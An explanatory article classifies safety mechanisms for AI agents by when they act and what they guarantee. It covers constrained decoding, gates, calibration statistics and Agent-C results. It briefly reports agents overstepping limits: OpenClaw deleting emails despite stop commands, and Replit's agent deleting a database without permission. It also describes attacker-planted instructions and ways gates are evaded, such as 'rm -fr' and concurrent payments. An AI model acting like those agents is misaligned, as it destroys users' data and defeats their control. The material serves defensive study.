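# Safety mechanisms for AI agents, classified by when they act and what they guarantee

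## What is an agent safety mechanism, and at what points can it act?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools and reads the results until it has finished a task. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, answer customers, sort email and pay bills. An agent's errors can therefore change things outside the conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such errors. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

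An agent safety mechanism is anything built into an agent, or placed around it, to keep its actions within stated rules. Examples include a line of code that refuses payments above a limit, a second model that checks outgoing email, a person who approves purchases, and a set of tests that engineers run before release. These mechanisms differ in when they act and what assurance they give.

### The agent loop, followed through one payment

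Engineers divide an agent into a model and a *harness*. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), this software determines what text the model receives, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run stops. The division matters for safety because the model only produces text, and any connection to a bank or a mail server runs through the harness.

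Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay Dana $200 for a repair. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent, and a payment goes through the same steps:

1. The harness assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will read: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request.
2. The model generates output one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. This step is *decoding*, and a mechanism that intervenes here shapes the call while the model is still writing it.
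3. The tokens add up to a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, here `transfer(to: "Dana", amount: 200)`. No money has moved yet, since the call is still only text. A mechanism that intervenes now acts *before the action*.
4. The harness runs the function, which sends an instruction to the bank, and the bank moves the money.
5. The harness appends the result, perhaps a confirmation number, to the context. A mechanism that intervenes from here on acts *after the action*.
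6. The model reads the longer context and generates again. The loop ends when it produces a message to the user instead of another tool call.

The fourth intervention point, *before deployment*, lies outside the loop altogether: engineers examine the agent before any user has asked it for anything.

A single request can lead to hundreds of passes through this loop, according to Bolin, and the context grows with each pass. Models can take in only a limited number of tokens, so harnesses shorten the history when it gets too long. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks for overflow after every tool result and compacts the context when it passes a threshold.

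Shortening the context can remove the instruction meant to keep the agent safe. Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, gave the personal agent OpenClaw access to an inbox and told it to take no action without approval. According to Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI*, the agent seems to have exceeded its memory limit and lost the earlier conversation. It began deleting emails and continued despite Yue's typed commands to stop, until Yue reached the computer and killed the process. An instruction in the context influences what the model is likely to write, but it does not check the output, and no part of the harness has to enforce it.

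### What each point offers

Decoding mechanisms act while the model is writing a tool call. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and other software picks one. If the user has registered five payees, that software can set the probability of every other name to zero, so the model cannot write a call that pays anyone else. The same technique can also enforce rules about the order of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes Agent-C, a system that steers generation towards a compliant tool call when the model would otherwise have written a forbidden one. But most applications reach a model through an interface that accepts and returns text and hides the tokens, so their developers can use only the constraints that the interface offers.

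A *gate* checks a finished call before it is executed. It receives the proposed action with all its arguments and can allow, block or replace the action, or escalate it to a person. Developers can add a gate to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In an example from Anthropic's reference documentation, the model requests the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The harness pauses and passes the command to a short script, which finds `rm -rf` and returns "deny". The harness then cancels the call and returns the reason to the model.

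How much a gate can catch depends on the information it receives. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states this formally, where H is the history of a run and π(H) is the part of it that a mechanism receives. If a harmful history H and a harmless history H′ give π(H) = π(H′), the mechanism cannot reliably decide which of the two to let through. The paper's example is an agent that investigates an outage, reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, and posts a summary of them to a team channel. Every call looks justified by itself, and a gate that receives only the final message cannot detect that the text derives from a secret. A gate also cannot examine actions that the model has not generated yet, which Dantas and colleagues consider a drawback of checking one step at a time.

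A check that runs after the action has more evidence than any earlier check, such as the bank's confirmation, the changed file or the error message, but it can prevent less. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, checks at this point "can't undo actions" because the tool has already run. They can still halt the loop before the next call, alert someone or start a recovery where possible.

Before deployment the position is different again. Engineers can read the harness's code, the list of tools and the rules, and they can run as many trials as they can afford. A flaw they fix at this stage disappears from every later run, and a tool they remove can cause no harm. What they lack is the actual request, and the actual emails and web pages that the agent will read next month. Dantas and colleagues note that methods which prove something about a workflow in advance need a finite workflow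 that someone has written down, whereas most deployed agents make up their steps as they go. (Other authors cut the timeline differently, Chen and colleagues into five stages and Dantas and colleagues into three.)

### Why irreversible actions make timing matter

The timing of a check matters mainly because some actions cannot be reversed. Chen and colleagues say that an effect *commits* when it becomes durable or visible to outsiders and the agent's own software can no longer automatically roll it back. For example, an email commits when it is sent, and an edit to a private copy of a file commits when someone copies it into the real workspace.

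Tools differ greatly in how easily their effects can be undone. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin without permission, but saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion. The data-security company Rubrik now sells snapshots that restore files, databases and code after an agent has damaged them. Bank transfers, and anything outside a company's own systems, are harder to undo, Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). Payment law and custom add to the difficulty. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, explains in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks hold customers responsible for purchases made by agents they have authorised.

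For the $200 payment to Dana, a check after step 4 can prevent a second mistaken transfer but will seldom recover the first. Designers can sometimes ease the tradeoff between acting early and knowing more by delaying the commit. Cordon, built by Chen and colleagues, holds outgoing messages in a queue and makes reversible changes in a private copy, then examines the whole task before releasing anything. This helps when the task can wait, but not when the agent needs the bank's reply to continue.

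### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, develops a theory of gates around a single example, and the same example, slightly adapted, serves throughout what follows. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. It must keep three rules:

- **Personal data:** it never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
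- **Payment cap:** its payments to any one recipient in a single day never add up to more than a fixed amount.
- **Revocation:** once the user has revoked its access, it sends nothing further.

Meta's agent Muse, which is already on the market, asks for permission before sensitive steps such as sending email or making purchases, and keeps an audit trail, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. Permission prompts can fail when users misunderstand what they are approving, as the technology reviewer Matt Robb found in September 2026. Robb had chosen "Always" at the permission prompt, thinking that Muse would still ask about individual offers, but Muse accepted a $600 offer for Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer the pickup address.

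Whether a transfer is acceptable depends on what came before it, so the rules have to apply to sequences of actions. The ordered record of the actions an agent has taken is its *trace*, and a *policy* is a rule that says which traces are allowed. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" instead means a model's learned behaviour.) Each of the three rules above is a policy. Gates suit these policies because every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. A gate therefore only has to refuse the step that would turn an allowed trace into a forbidden one.

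For the payment cap this takes a little arithmetic. The gate stores one running total for each recipient and day. It allows a transfer of amount *v* only if

*spent* + *v* ≤ *cap*.

If the cap is $500 and the agent has already paid Dana $450 today, the rule allows a further payment of $50 but not one of $100. The revocation rule needs only one stored bit, which flips when the user revokes access. Ordinary software can check both rules exactly if it has a complete record of payments and, for the cap, a clock that the agent cannot alter.

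The personal-data rule is harder to check than whether a recipient is on a list, because a judge has to interpret the text. An email about "the tenant upstairs who has just come home from surgery" contains no name, number or address, but it plainly reveals something private. A *judge* is a fallible evaluator, either a model or a person, that decides whether an action breaks a policy. Ray treats a judge as a score with a threshold. A higher score means the action looks more like a violation, and the gate blocks any action whose score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the *miss rate*, the share of violating actions that get through, but tends to raise the *false-block rate*, the share of compliant actions that the judge stops.

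A threshold can eliminate both kinds of error only if the judge separates the two groups perfectly, and none of the judges that Ray measured did. Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes legitimate user tasks with attackers' goals. Given a random violating instruction and a random compliant one, the judges scored the violating one higher between 66% and 86% of the time, depending on the judge. A perfect judge would always do so, and random guessing would do so half the time. Because the judges scored bare instructions rather than emails in their full context, these figures are only a rough guide to how well a judge would spot personal data.

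Judges and gates are separate, though people often confuse them. The payment cap's gate contains no judge, and a judge can work without a gate, as when a model reads yesterday's log and reports what it finds.

### Why the moment of action is not enough

The assurance that a mechanism gives falls into one of four types, each with conditions that need careful statement:

- A *deterministic guarantee* means that the policy holds on every run, provided the stated assumptions hold.
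- A *statistical guarantee* puts a bound on the probability of a violation, provided future cases resemble those used for calibration.
- *Coverage-based assurance* means that someone has tested a stated share of a declared set of cases, rules or paths, and claims nothing about the rest.
- *No guarantee* means that the mechanism may well help, but nobody has established any of the above.

Mechanisms that act at the same point can differ in which of these they offer. In Claude Code, a developer can check tool calls before they run by attaching either a script or a written question, which the harness sends to a Claude model for a yes or no. Either check can stop the call. The script gives the same answer to the same command every time, while the model's answer is a judgement and can be wrong. Model-based checking is no longer niche. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced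 in August 2026 that on most of its subscription plans, a classifier would examine each tool call in place of a permission prompt, unless the user had fixed another setting.

The script's certainty covers only the rule it encodes, so it isn't always the better check. In Anthropic's example, the rule looks for the characters `rm -rf`. The script would miss `rm -fr`, which deletes the same folder, though a competent judge would probably catch it. The script also has to run properly, because Claude Code blocks the call when the script exits with code 2 but lets the action go ahead if the script crashes with another error code.

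## What does each type of guarantee promise?

The four types of assurance differ in what they claim and what would disprove it. The table gives an example of each, with invented figures, for the assistant that sends email and makes payments. An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on a task.

| Type | Example of a claim | What the claim ranges over | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The assistant's payments to one recipient never exceed the daily cap. | Every sequence of actions that the model could propose | One sequence that exceeds the cap while all the assumptions hold |
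| Statistical | The probability that an episode leaks personal data is at most 5%. | Future episodes that resemble the calibration data, on average | An average above 5% when people repeat the whole procedure many times |
| Coverage-based | Engineers tested 18 of 20 listed payment situations. | The 20 listed situations | A situation counted as tested that no test exercised |
| None | The judge missed 12% of violations on a benchmark. | The cases in that benchmark | A different result on the same cases |

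### Deterministic guarantees

Ray calls a gate *sound* if the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the model proposes. The gate that enforces the payment cap is sound because each recipient's total for the day starts at zero and the gate refuses any payment that would push that total over the cap. This proof does not depend on the model's behaviour, so it holds even if the model misreads a bill or follows instructions that an attacker planted in an email.

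The proof does depend on the software around the gate, because it assumes that the gate handles one payment at a time. Suppose Dana has again received $450 of the $500 allowed today, and the harness sends two payments of $50 to the gate at the same moment. If the gate checks both before it records either, it compares each with the old total of $450 and allows both. Each check is correct, but the two payments bring Dana's total for the day to $550.

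Two deterministic checks can offer quite different protection because they rest on different assumptions. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies a gate called the Open Agent Passport. The paper assumes that the harness calls the gate correctly, that the gate's code runs deterministically, and that nobody has compromised the keys that sign the agent's permissions. Under these conditions, the gate should hold even if an attacker controls some of the text that the model reads. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies checks that refuse any action they cannot verify. It assumes that the model makes mistakes but that there is no attacker, and that the software carries out approved actions faithfully.

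A guarantee no longer applies if one of its assumptions fails, so a user can lose money even though nobody has disproved the guarantee.

A deterministic guarantee covers only the rule as written, so a cap of $500 a day still permits a $500 payment to a swindler. Only some rules can be enforced exactly. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), software can exactly enforce a ban on a regular pattern of phrasings, but not an idealised rule that judges text by whether it is true. If a model can produce any text, every guard for such a rule is wrong about infinitely many possible outputs, though these may be rare enough for the guard to be useful.

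Even a gate that blocks everything is sound, so Ray also defines *transparency*. A gate is transparent if it never blocks or alters an action when the proposed trace complies with the policy. The payment-cap gate is both sound and transparent.

### Repeatable verdicts and guaranteed outcomes

Developers also call a check "deterministic" when it always returns the same verdict on the same input. Uchibeke defines the term as "Same inputs, same decision. No sampling, no temperature." This property of the procedure is different from a deterministic guarantee, which is about the outcome.

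A model that checks emails for personal data can give repeatable verdicts that are wrong. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable one. If the model wrongly classifies the email about the tenant who has just come home from surgery as harmless, at temperature zero it should do so every time, and the gate will release the email every time. Repeatability can even help an attacker, who needs to find only one wording that gets through and can then reuse it.

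Checks that don't use a model can make the same mistake every time too. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a checker that uses logical rules to decide whether an agent may use a new tool. Given the same facts about a tool, the rules always produce the same decision. In a test on 16 tools, half of which had hidden malicious behaviour, the checker at its best judged 14 correctly (about 88%). Adding facts from the tools' source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led the checker to block more harmless tools.

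A guaranteed outcome also doesn't require repeatable verdicts. A gate could ask the user to confirm a random one in ten payments, so the same request might be treated differently on different days. The cap would still hold on every run as long as the gate also refused every payment that would exceed it.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a model's output fully repeatable either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two small OpenAI models changed their verdicts when judging the same question again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced this flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, the flip rate of GPT-4.1-mini was still 50%. The likely causes are small rounding differences and the way the provider processes requests in batches.

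### Statistical guarantees

When a gate relies on a fallible judge, the best available claim is usually a bound on probability:

P(unsafe episode) ≤ δ.

To obtain such a bound, engineers run the judge on a sample of known violations and use the results to choose its threshold, a step called *calibration*. Ray proves a bound of this form, but its probability is an average over both the calibration sample and future episodes, so the bound can fail for a particular calibration sample.

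Suppose δ is 5% and many companies calibrate the same judge, each on its own random sample. Half of them get gates that let a violation through in 2% of episodes, and the other half get gates that do so in 8%. The average is 5%, so the bound holds. But a company in the second half can't tell from its certificate that its risk is 8%. One leaked email therefore does not refute the bound, and one company's bad record might not either.

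Ray's bound also requires *exchangeability*. The violations in the calibration sample and those in deployment must be interchangeable, as if they had been pooled and split at random. This condition can fail if a new group of customers arrives, the model is updated, or an attacker writes text to fool the judge. It does allow the steps within one episode to depend on each other, as an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones.

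Like soundness, a statistical bound does not ensure that the agent is useful. Calibration can select a threshold so strict that the gate blocks everything, and the bound then holds trivially.

### From one action to a whole episode

A miss rate describes a single action, but users care about whole episodes. Suppose an agent proposes H actions, all of which violate the policy, and the judge misses each one with probability β, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is

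1 − (1 − β)^H.

With a miss rate of 1% and 50 violating actions, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%.

Most agents do not attempt a violation at every step. If each action is a violation with probability q, Ray's formula becomes 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. With an average of one violation in every 50 actions, the risk over 50 actions drops from 39.5% to about 1%. The higher figure is appropriate for an agent that an attacker has taken over, and the lower one for an agent that makes occasional mistakes.

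Both figures assume that the judge's misses are independent, which is doubtful when one judge makes all the decisions. If an agent sends 50 emails with the same wording, the judge may miss either all of them or none, in which case the risk for the episode is 1%, the same as for a single email. If the judge never misses more than one action per episode, the risks add up to 50%. Without the independence assumption, a 1% miss rate on each of 50 violating actions means the episode's risk could be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

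*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. The paper also reports measurements of this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks through text commands. For both models tested there, a step was more likely to succeed when all the earlier steps had.

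Designers can plan for the worst case by dividing the allowed risk equally among the actions. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of each miss, so a miss rate of at most δ/H per action keeps the episode's risk within δ, however the misses depend on one another. Ray's bound uses this division. Under this plan, keeping the risk within 5% over 50 violating actions requires a judge that misses no more than 0.1% of violations.

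### What 300 clean tests show

Engineers can estimate a failure rate by running many trials and counting the failures. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

When the failure rate is 0.99%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent random trials is 5%. At any higher failure rate, the chance is smaller. So 300 such trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The usual shortcut is the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

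Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By Kaur's calculation, establishing a bound of 1% requires at least 299 clean trials, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. The judge that may miss only 0.1% of violations would therefore have to catch about 3,000 random violations in a row to show that it meets that limit. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the same rule to plan its experiments, which need a few hundred runs in each condition to show that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time.

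Now suppose engineers write the 300 tests by hand to cover every type of recipient and personal data on a list, and the assistant passes them all. The rule of three no longer applies, because (1 − p)^300 is the probability of a clean record only if each test is a random draw from the situations the agent will face. If the assistant leaks data only when it forwards a long thread with a private message quoted at the bottom, and the list includes no such thread, it will pass every test even if a fifth of real requests involve such threads. Kaur states the general result that, without an assumption linking the tests to deployment, a clean record puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

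Tests chosen by hand are better than random trials for situations that are rare but important. If users revoke access in the middle of a task once in 10,000 episodes, 300 random trials have only a 3% chance of including such a case, but an engineer can write a test for it directly.

Tests also provide less evidence if they resemble each other. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 12 templates with 25 variants each. Kaur's correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 tests provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%, though the correction is approximate.

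Attempts by human attackers need even more careful interpretation. Kaur would count a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if the expert adapted each prompt to the previous reply. Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport against attackers competing for a $5,000 bounty, and under a restrictive policy none of 879 attempts succeeded. These attempts were not independent random draws from future attacks, so 3/879, or 0.34%, is not an upper bound on the success rate of those attacks. A deterministic guarantee does not need such a bound, so the attempts are more useful as a test of its assumptions, such as the assumption that the harness calls the gate every time.

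The same valid test record can support very different claims about deployment, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. They want to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in deployment. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports this conclusion for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports it for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than from the evaluators' prepared starting points, an assumption the tests do not check.

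### Three meanings of "coverage"

Coverage-based assurance measures *test coverage*, the share of a declared list that engineers have tested. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies this to regulation by measuring the share of declared rules that at least one test scenario exercises. The ratio is exact, but it leaves out any rule missing from the list. It also does not show that the agent passed, since a scenario exercises a rule whether the agent follows or breaks it.

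*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. Its coverage is the probability that the set contains an acceptable answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) gets the candidates by asking a model the same question several times and ranks them by frequency. A person then checks the top answer on 50 to 100 questions to provide the calibration data.

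Suppose a user with three friends called Dana writes "pay Dana". A set of possible recipients with 95% coverage might contain two of the three. The 95% is a statistical guarantee about future requests that resemble the calibration data, not a measure of how many situations engineers have tested. A method can reach 95% by returning large sets, which don't help the assistant determine whom to pay.

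*Mediation coverage* is the share of an agent's routes to the outside world that pass through a check. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) explain in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it is placed. Suppose every call to the email and transfer tools passes through a gate, but the assistant can also run shell commands that reach the bank's website. The gate covers two routes out of three. The payment cap holds for the assistant as a whole only if every route by which money can leave either passes through the gate or is blocked by something else.

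Definitions of mediation coverage vary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies seven points in an agent's operation where the surrounding software could call a check, and defines coverage as the fraction of those points where it does. A system that checks only at the moment of action therefore scores one seventh, even if it checks every action.

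### No guarantee

Many mechanisms are supported only by benchmark results. The review by Dantas and colleagues separates benchmark scores from proofs, and 9 of its 38 studies rely mainly on judge models, training or other heuristics, which offer no formal guarantee of soundness. Agent-SafetyBench, one of the benchmarks in the review, contains 2,000 test cases, and none of the 16 agents evaluated on it scored above 60%. Developers can use results like this to compare agents and discard mechanisms that clearly do not work, but not to predict how often the payment assistant will fail, because its users and emails differ from the benchmark's cases.

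Whether a mechanism has a guarantee depends on the evidence as well as the design. A 12% miss rate on a public benchmark does not give a judge a guarantee. If engineers calibrate the same judge on a random sample of violating emails from their own company, they can get a statistical bound for similar emails. If they later replace the model behind the assistant, the assistant's violations may look different, and the bound no longer applies until they recalibrate the judge.

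## What can be enforced while the model is generating text?

Decoding is the earliest point in the agent loop where software can enforce a rule. *Constrained decoding* limits which calls the model can write. It can give a deterministic guarantee for rules that ordinary software can check exactly.

### From token scores to a valid tool call

The probabilities from which the software draws each token start out as scores, or *logits*. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

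pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Constrained decoding adds a step between scoring the possible next tokens and drawing one. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes a component called a *completion engine*, which tries each token as a continuation of the text so far and marks those that would break the constraint. The software sets the marked tokens' scores to minus infinity, so their probability becomes zero and the probabilities of the other tokens grow in proportion. It then draws a token as usual and repeats these steps for the next one.

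Suppose the assistant has written `transfer(to: "` and the user has registered only two payees, Dana and Luis. The model gives Mallory a probability of 70%, Dana 24% and Luis 6%. (For simplicity, each name is a single token.) The engine removes Mallory, which leaves Dana with 80% and Luis with 20%.

Masking can also be dangerous in this example if the user did ask to pay Mallory. A gate would have stopped the payment, but the mask turns it into a payment to someone else. Designers therefore need to let the model decline to choose a recipient, for example by permitting a value that means "none of these" or by letting it abandon the call.

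For tool calls, the constraint is usually a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) describes an engine for agents that choose among dozens or hundreds of tools. The model writes ordinary text until it produces the marker that opens a tool call. The tool's name then determines which arguments the grammar accepts, so `transfer` requires a payee and a number, while `send_email` requires an address and a body. When the call is complete, the model can write freely again.

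Checking every token in the vocabulary at each step would be slow. But the current position in the grammar is enough to determine whether most tokens are valid, so the engine can store those results and reuse them for other tools with similar arguments. Li and colleagues report that their engine adds almost no delay. Developers can use it in the model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang.

A well-formed tool call can still be harmful. For example, a payment of $5,000 to Dana has the same form as one of $50. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that misuse of the technique could produce well-formed but malicious tool calls.

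Designers can put some policies into the grammar. The harness could rebuild the grammar before each payment so that it accepts only amounts within Dana's remaining allowance for the day. The grammar could also restrict all email to approved recipients. That would satisfy the personal-data rule but block harmless email to everyone else, so the mechanism would be sound without being transparent.

A mask can also lead the model into a dead end if it only checks whether the text so far is acceptable. Suppose a payment reference must have exactly ten characters and end in the invoice number 4471. If the model fills the first seven characters with a description, it has broken no rule yet, but the number no longer fits. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a system for generating robot plans, avoids this by multiplying each token's probability by the estimated chance that a valid ending will follow:

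new probability ∝ p(token) × P(valid ending | text so far, token).

A token that rules out every valid ending gets a probability of exactly zero, so the constraint always holds. Among the remaining tokens, the formula gives higher probability to those that lead to natural text.

### Agent-C and rules about the order of calls

A grammar describes a single output, but "authenticate before reading an account" is a rule about a call and the calls that came before it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. Developers write them in a small language with five main predicates:

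- `Forall`: every call to a tool meets a condition.
- `Exists`: at least one call to a tool meets a condition.
- `Before`: whenever the agent calls A, it must already have called B.
- `After`: whenever the agent calls A, it must call B at some later point.
- `Seq`: the agent must call A and later B.

Developers can join these with "and", "or" and "not", and can refer to a call's arguments, the outputs of earlier calls and data that the tools hold.

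One of the paper's examples is a shop's customer-service agent that must identify a customer before it opens an order. Agent-C translates this `Before` rule into a formula of first-order logic. Slightly simplified, with *t* and *t′* as steps in the trace and *o* as an order, it reads

∀t, o: reads(t, o) → ∃t′ < t: finds_user(t′) ∧ output(t′) = owner(o).

The agent may read an order only if, at an earlier step, it looked up a user and the look-up returned the owner of that order.

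To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a *solver*. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Agent-C uses Z3 to check whether the trace has any continuation that satisfies every rule.

In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives an order number. Agent-C handles the request as follows:

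1. The model starts to write `get_order_details`. While it writes, Agent-C enforces the grammar of tool calls and checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the order's owner and runs the solver. The trace contains no earlier look-up of a user, and no later step can change that, so the formulas cannot all be true.
3. Agent-C discards the call before the harness can run it, and *backtracks*: it deletes the tokens back to the start of the tool name and lets the model write again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
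4. The model writes `find_user_id_by_email` with Sofia's address. The rule sets no condition for this call, so the harness runs it and adds the result to the trace.
5. The model proposes `get_order_details` again. The look-up has now returned the owner of the order, so the solver accepts the call. If Sofia had given the number of someone else's order, the solver would have rejected it.

Only the grammar and type checks can run on a half-written call, because the solver needs all the arguments. Agent-C releases a call only when the solver confirms that the formulas can be true together. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C withholds the call, so no rule is broken. If the model keeps proposing forbidden calls, Agent-C stops after a fixed number of attempts and issues a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

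Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after Agent-C adds a call. The guarantee is weaker for `After` rules, because Agent-C can block a forbidden call but cannot make the model write a required one. For example, if an agent must close every file it opens, the solver allows it to open a file because the agent can still close it later, but the model may never write that call. Agent-C then ends the run in an error state, and the proof of full compliance covers only runs that end normally.

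### Compliance, task success and cost

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations across 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customers. The agents ran on three open models (Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

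With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in 100% of tasks. Open models followed them in an average of 82.27% of tasks with AgentSpec (a rule-based gate), 73.8% with DynaGuard (which uses a second model as a judge), and 37.79% with no guardrail. Closed models with no guardrail averaged 80.56%.

These averages combine the ordinary tasks with a much smaller number of adversarial ones, which hides how poorly the closed models did under attack. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 24% of adversarial ones. In 29% of the adversarial retail tasks, it carried out everything the attacker wanted.

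Perfect compliance follows from the proof, so the 100% mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The task success results are more informative because no proof covers them. The table gives the *safe success rate* on ordinary tasks, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the policy. The first figure in each cell is for retail and the second is for airline.

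| Model | No guardrail | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% / 12.0% | 7.2% / 16.8% | 29.4% / 26.7% | 42.1% / 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% / 14.7% | 8.4% / 24.0% | 32.0% / 34.0% | 52.8% / 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% / 17.3% | 9.6% / 17.0% | 37.4% / 38.7% | 53.3% / 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% / 42.0% | not tested | not tested | 80.5% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% / 38.0% | not tested | not tested | 73.6% / 42.8% |

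Agent-C had the highest success rate in every comparison except the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec did better. Part of the gain over unguarded agents comes from how success is defined, because a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure. Without a guardrail, the open models broke rules in most tasks, so they had the most room to improve. The closed models improved by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Even with perfect compliance, every model failed more than half of the airline tasks.

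The checks also take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, 333 without a guardrail, 409 under AgentSpec and 494 under DynaGuard.

### When the token scores are hidden

A mask needs the model's score for every token, and companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide these. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, Agent-C therefore waits for a complete call, checks it and, if it breaks a rule, asks the model for another. In this form, Agent-C is a check before the action with automatic retries. (Published classifications differ over where Agent-C belongs.)

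Kamath and colleagues ran both versions on Qwen3-8B, which shows the effect of access to token scores. Compliance was 100% either way. Without backtracking, the safe success rate fell from 42.1% to 36.5% on retail tasks and from 39.3% to 36.7% on airline tasks. Token use changed more sharply. On airline tasks, each request to the agent used 6,522 input tokens instead of 3,885 and 899 output tokens instead of 415. Of those output tokens, Agent-C discarded 498 with whole-call retries but only 23 with backtracking. For this kind of rule, access to token scores reduces token use and raises the success rate somewhat, but it does not strengthen the guarantee.

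Some providers apply constraints on their own servers. In OpenAI's strict mode, a tool call's arguments always fit the developer's schema if the schema uses only supported features. XGrammar's *OpenAI Tool Call Schema* documents another setting, which limits the model to a chosen set of tools.

A harness could approximate the authentication rule by combining the two. It could offer only the user look-up tool at first, then add the order tool with a schema that accepts only that customer's order numbers. The developer would have to trust the provider's software to apply the schema correctly. A schema also restricts little when a tool accepts free-form text. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes such tools as an alternative to tools with fixed arguments.

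### Shifting probabilities without ruling anything out

Other decoding methods make unsafe output less likely but leave it possible. For text, they may use another model's scores to steer the output away from toxic continuations. Much of the recent work concerns robots, whose models choose actions such as "move ahead" and "rotate left" the way a language model chooses tokens.

*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) compares the two approaches within one system, SafeDec. The hard version predicts where each action would take the robot and sets the action's score to minus infinity if the new position breaks a rule. The soft version calculates a number *r*, which is positive if the predicted position satisfies the rule and more negative the worse the violation. It then adjusts the action's score *z*:

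new score = z + β · exp(α · r).

The constants α and β control how strongly safety affects the choice of action. Because the adjustment is finite, every action keeps a nonzero probability. SafeDec allows this because the predictions can be wrong, and an action that looks unsafe may be the one the robot needs.

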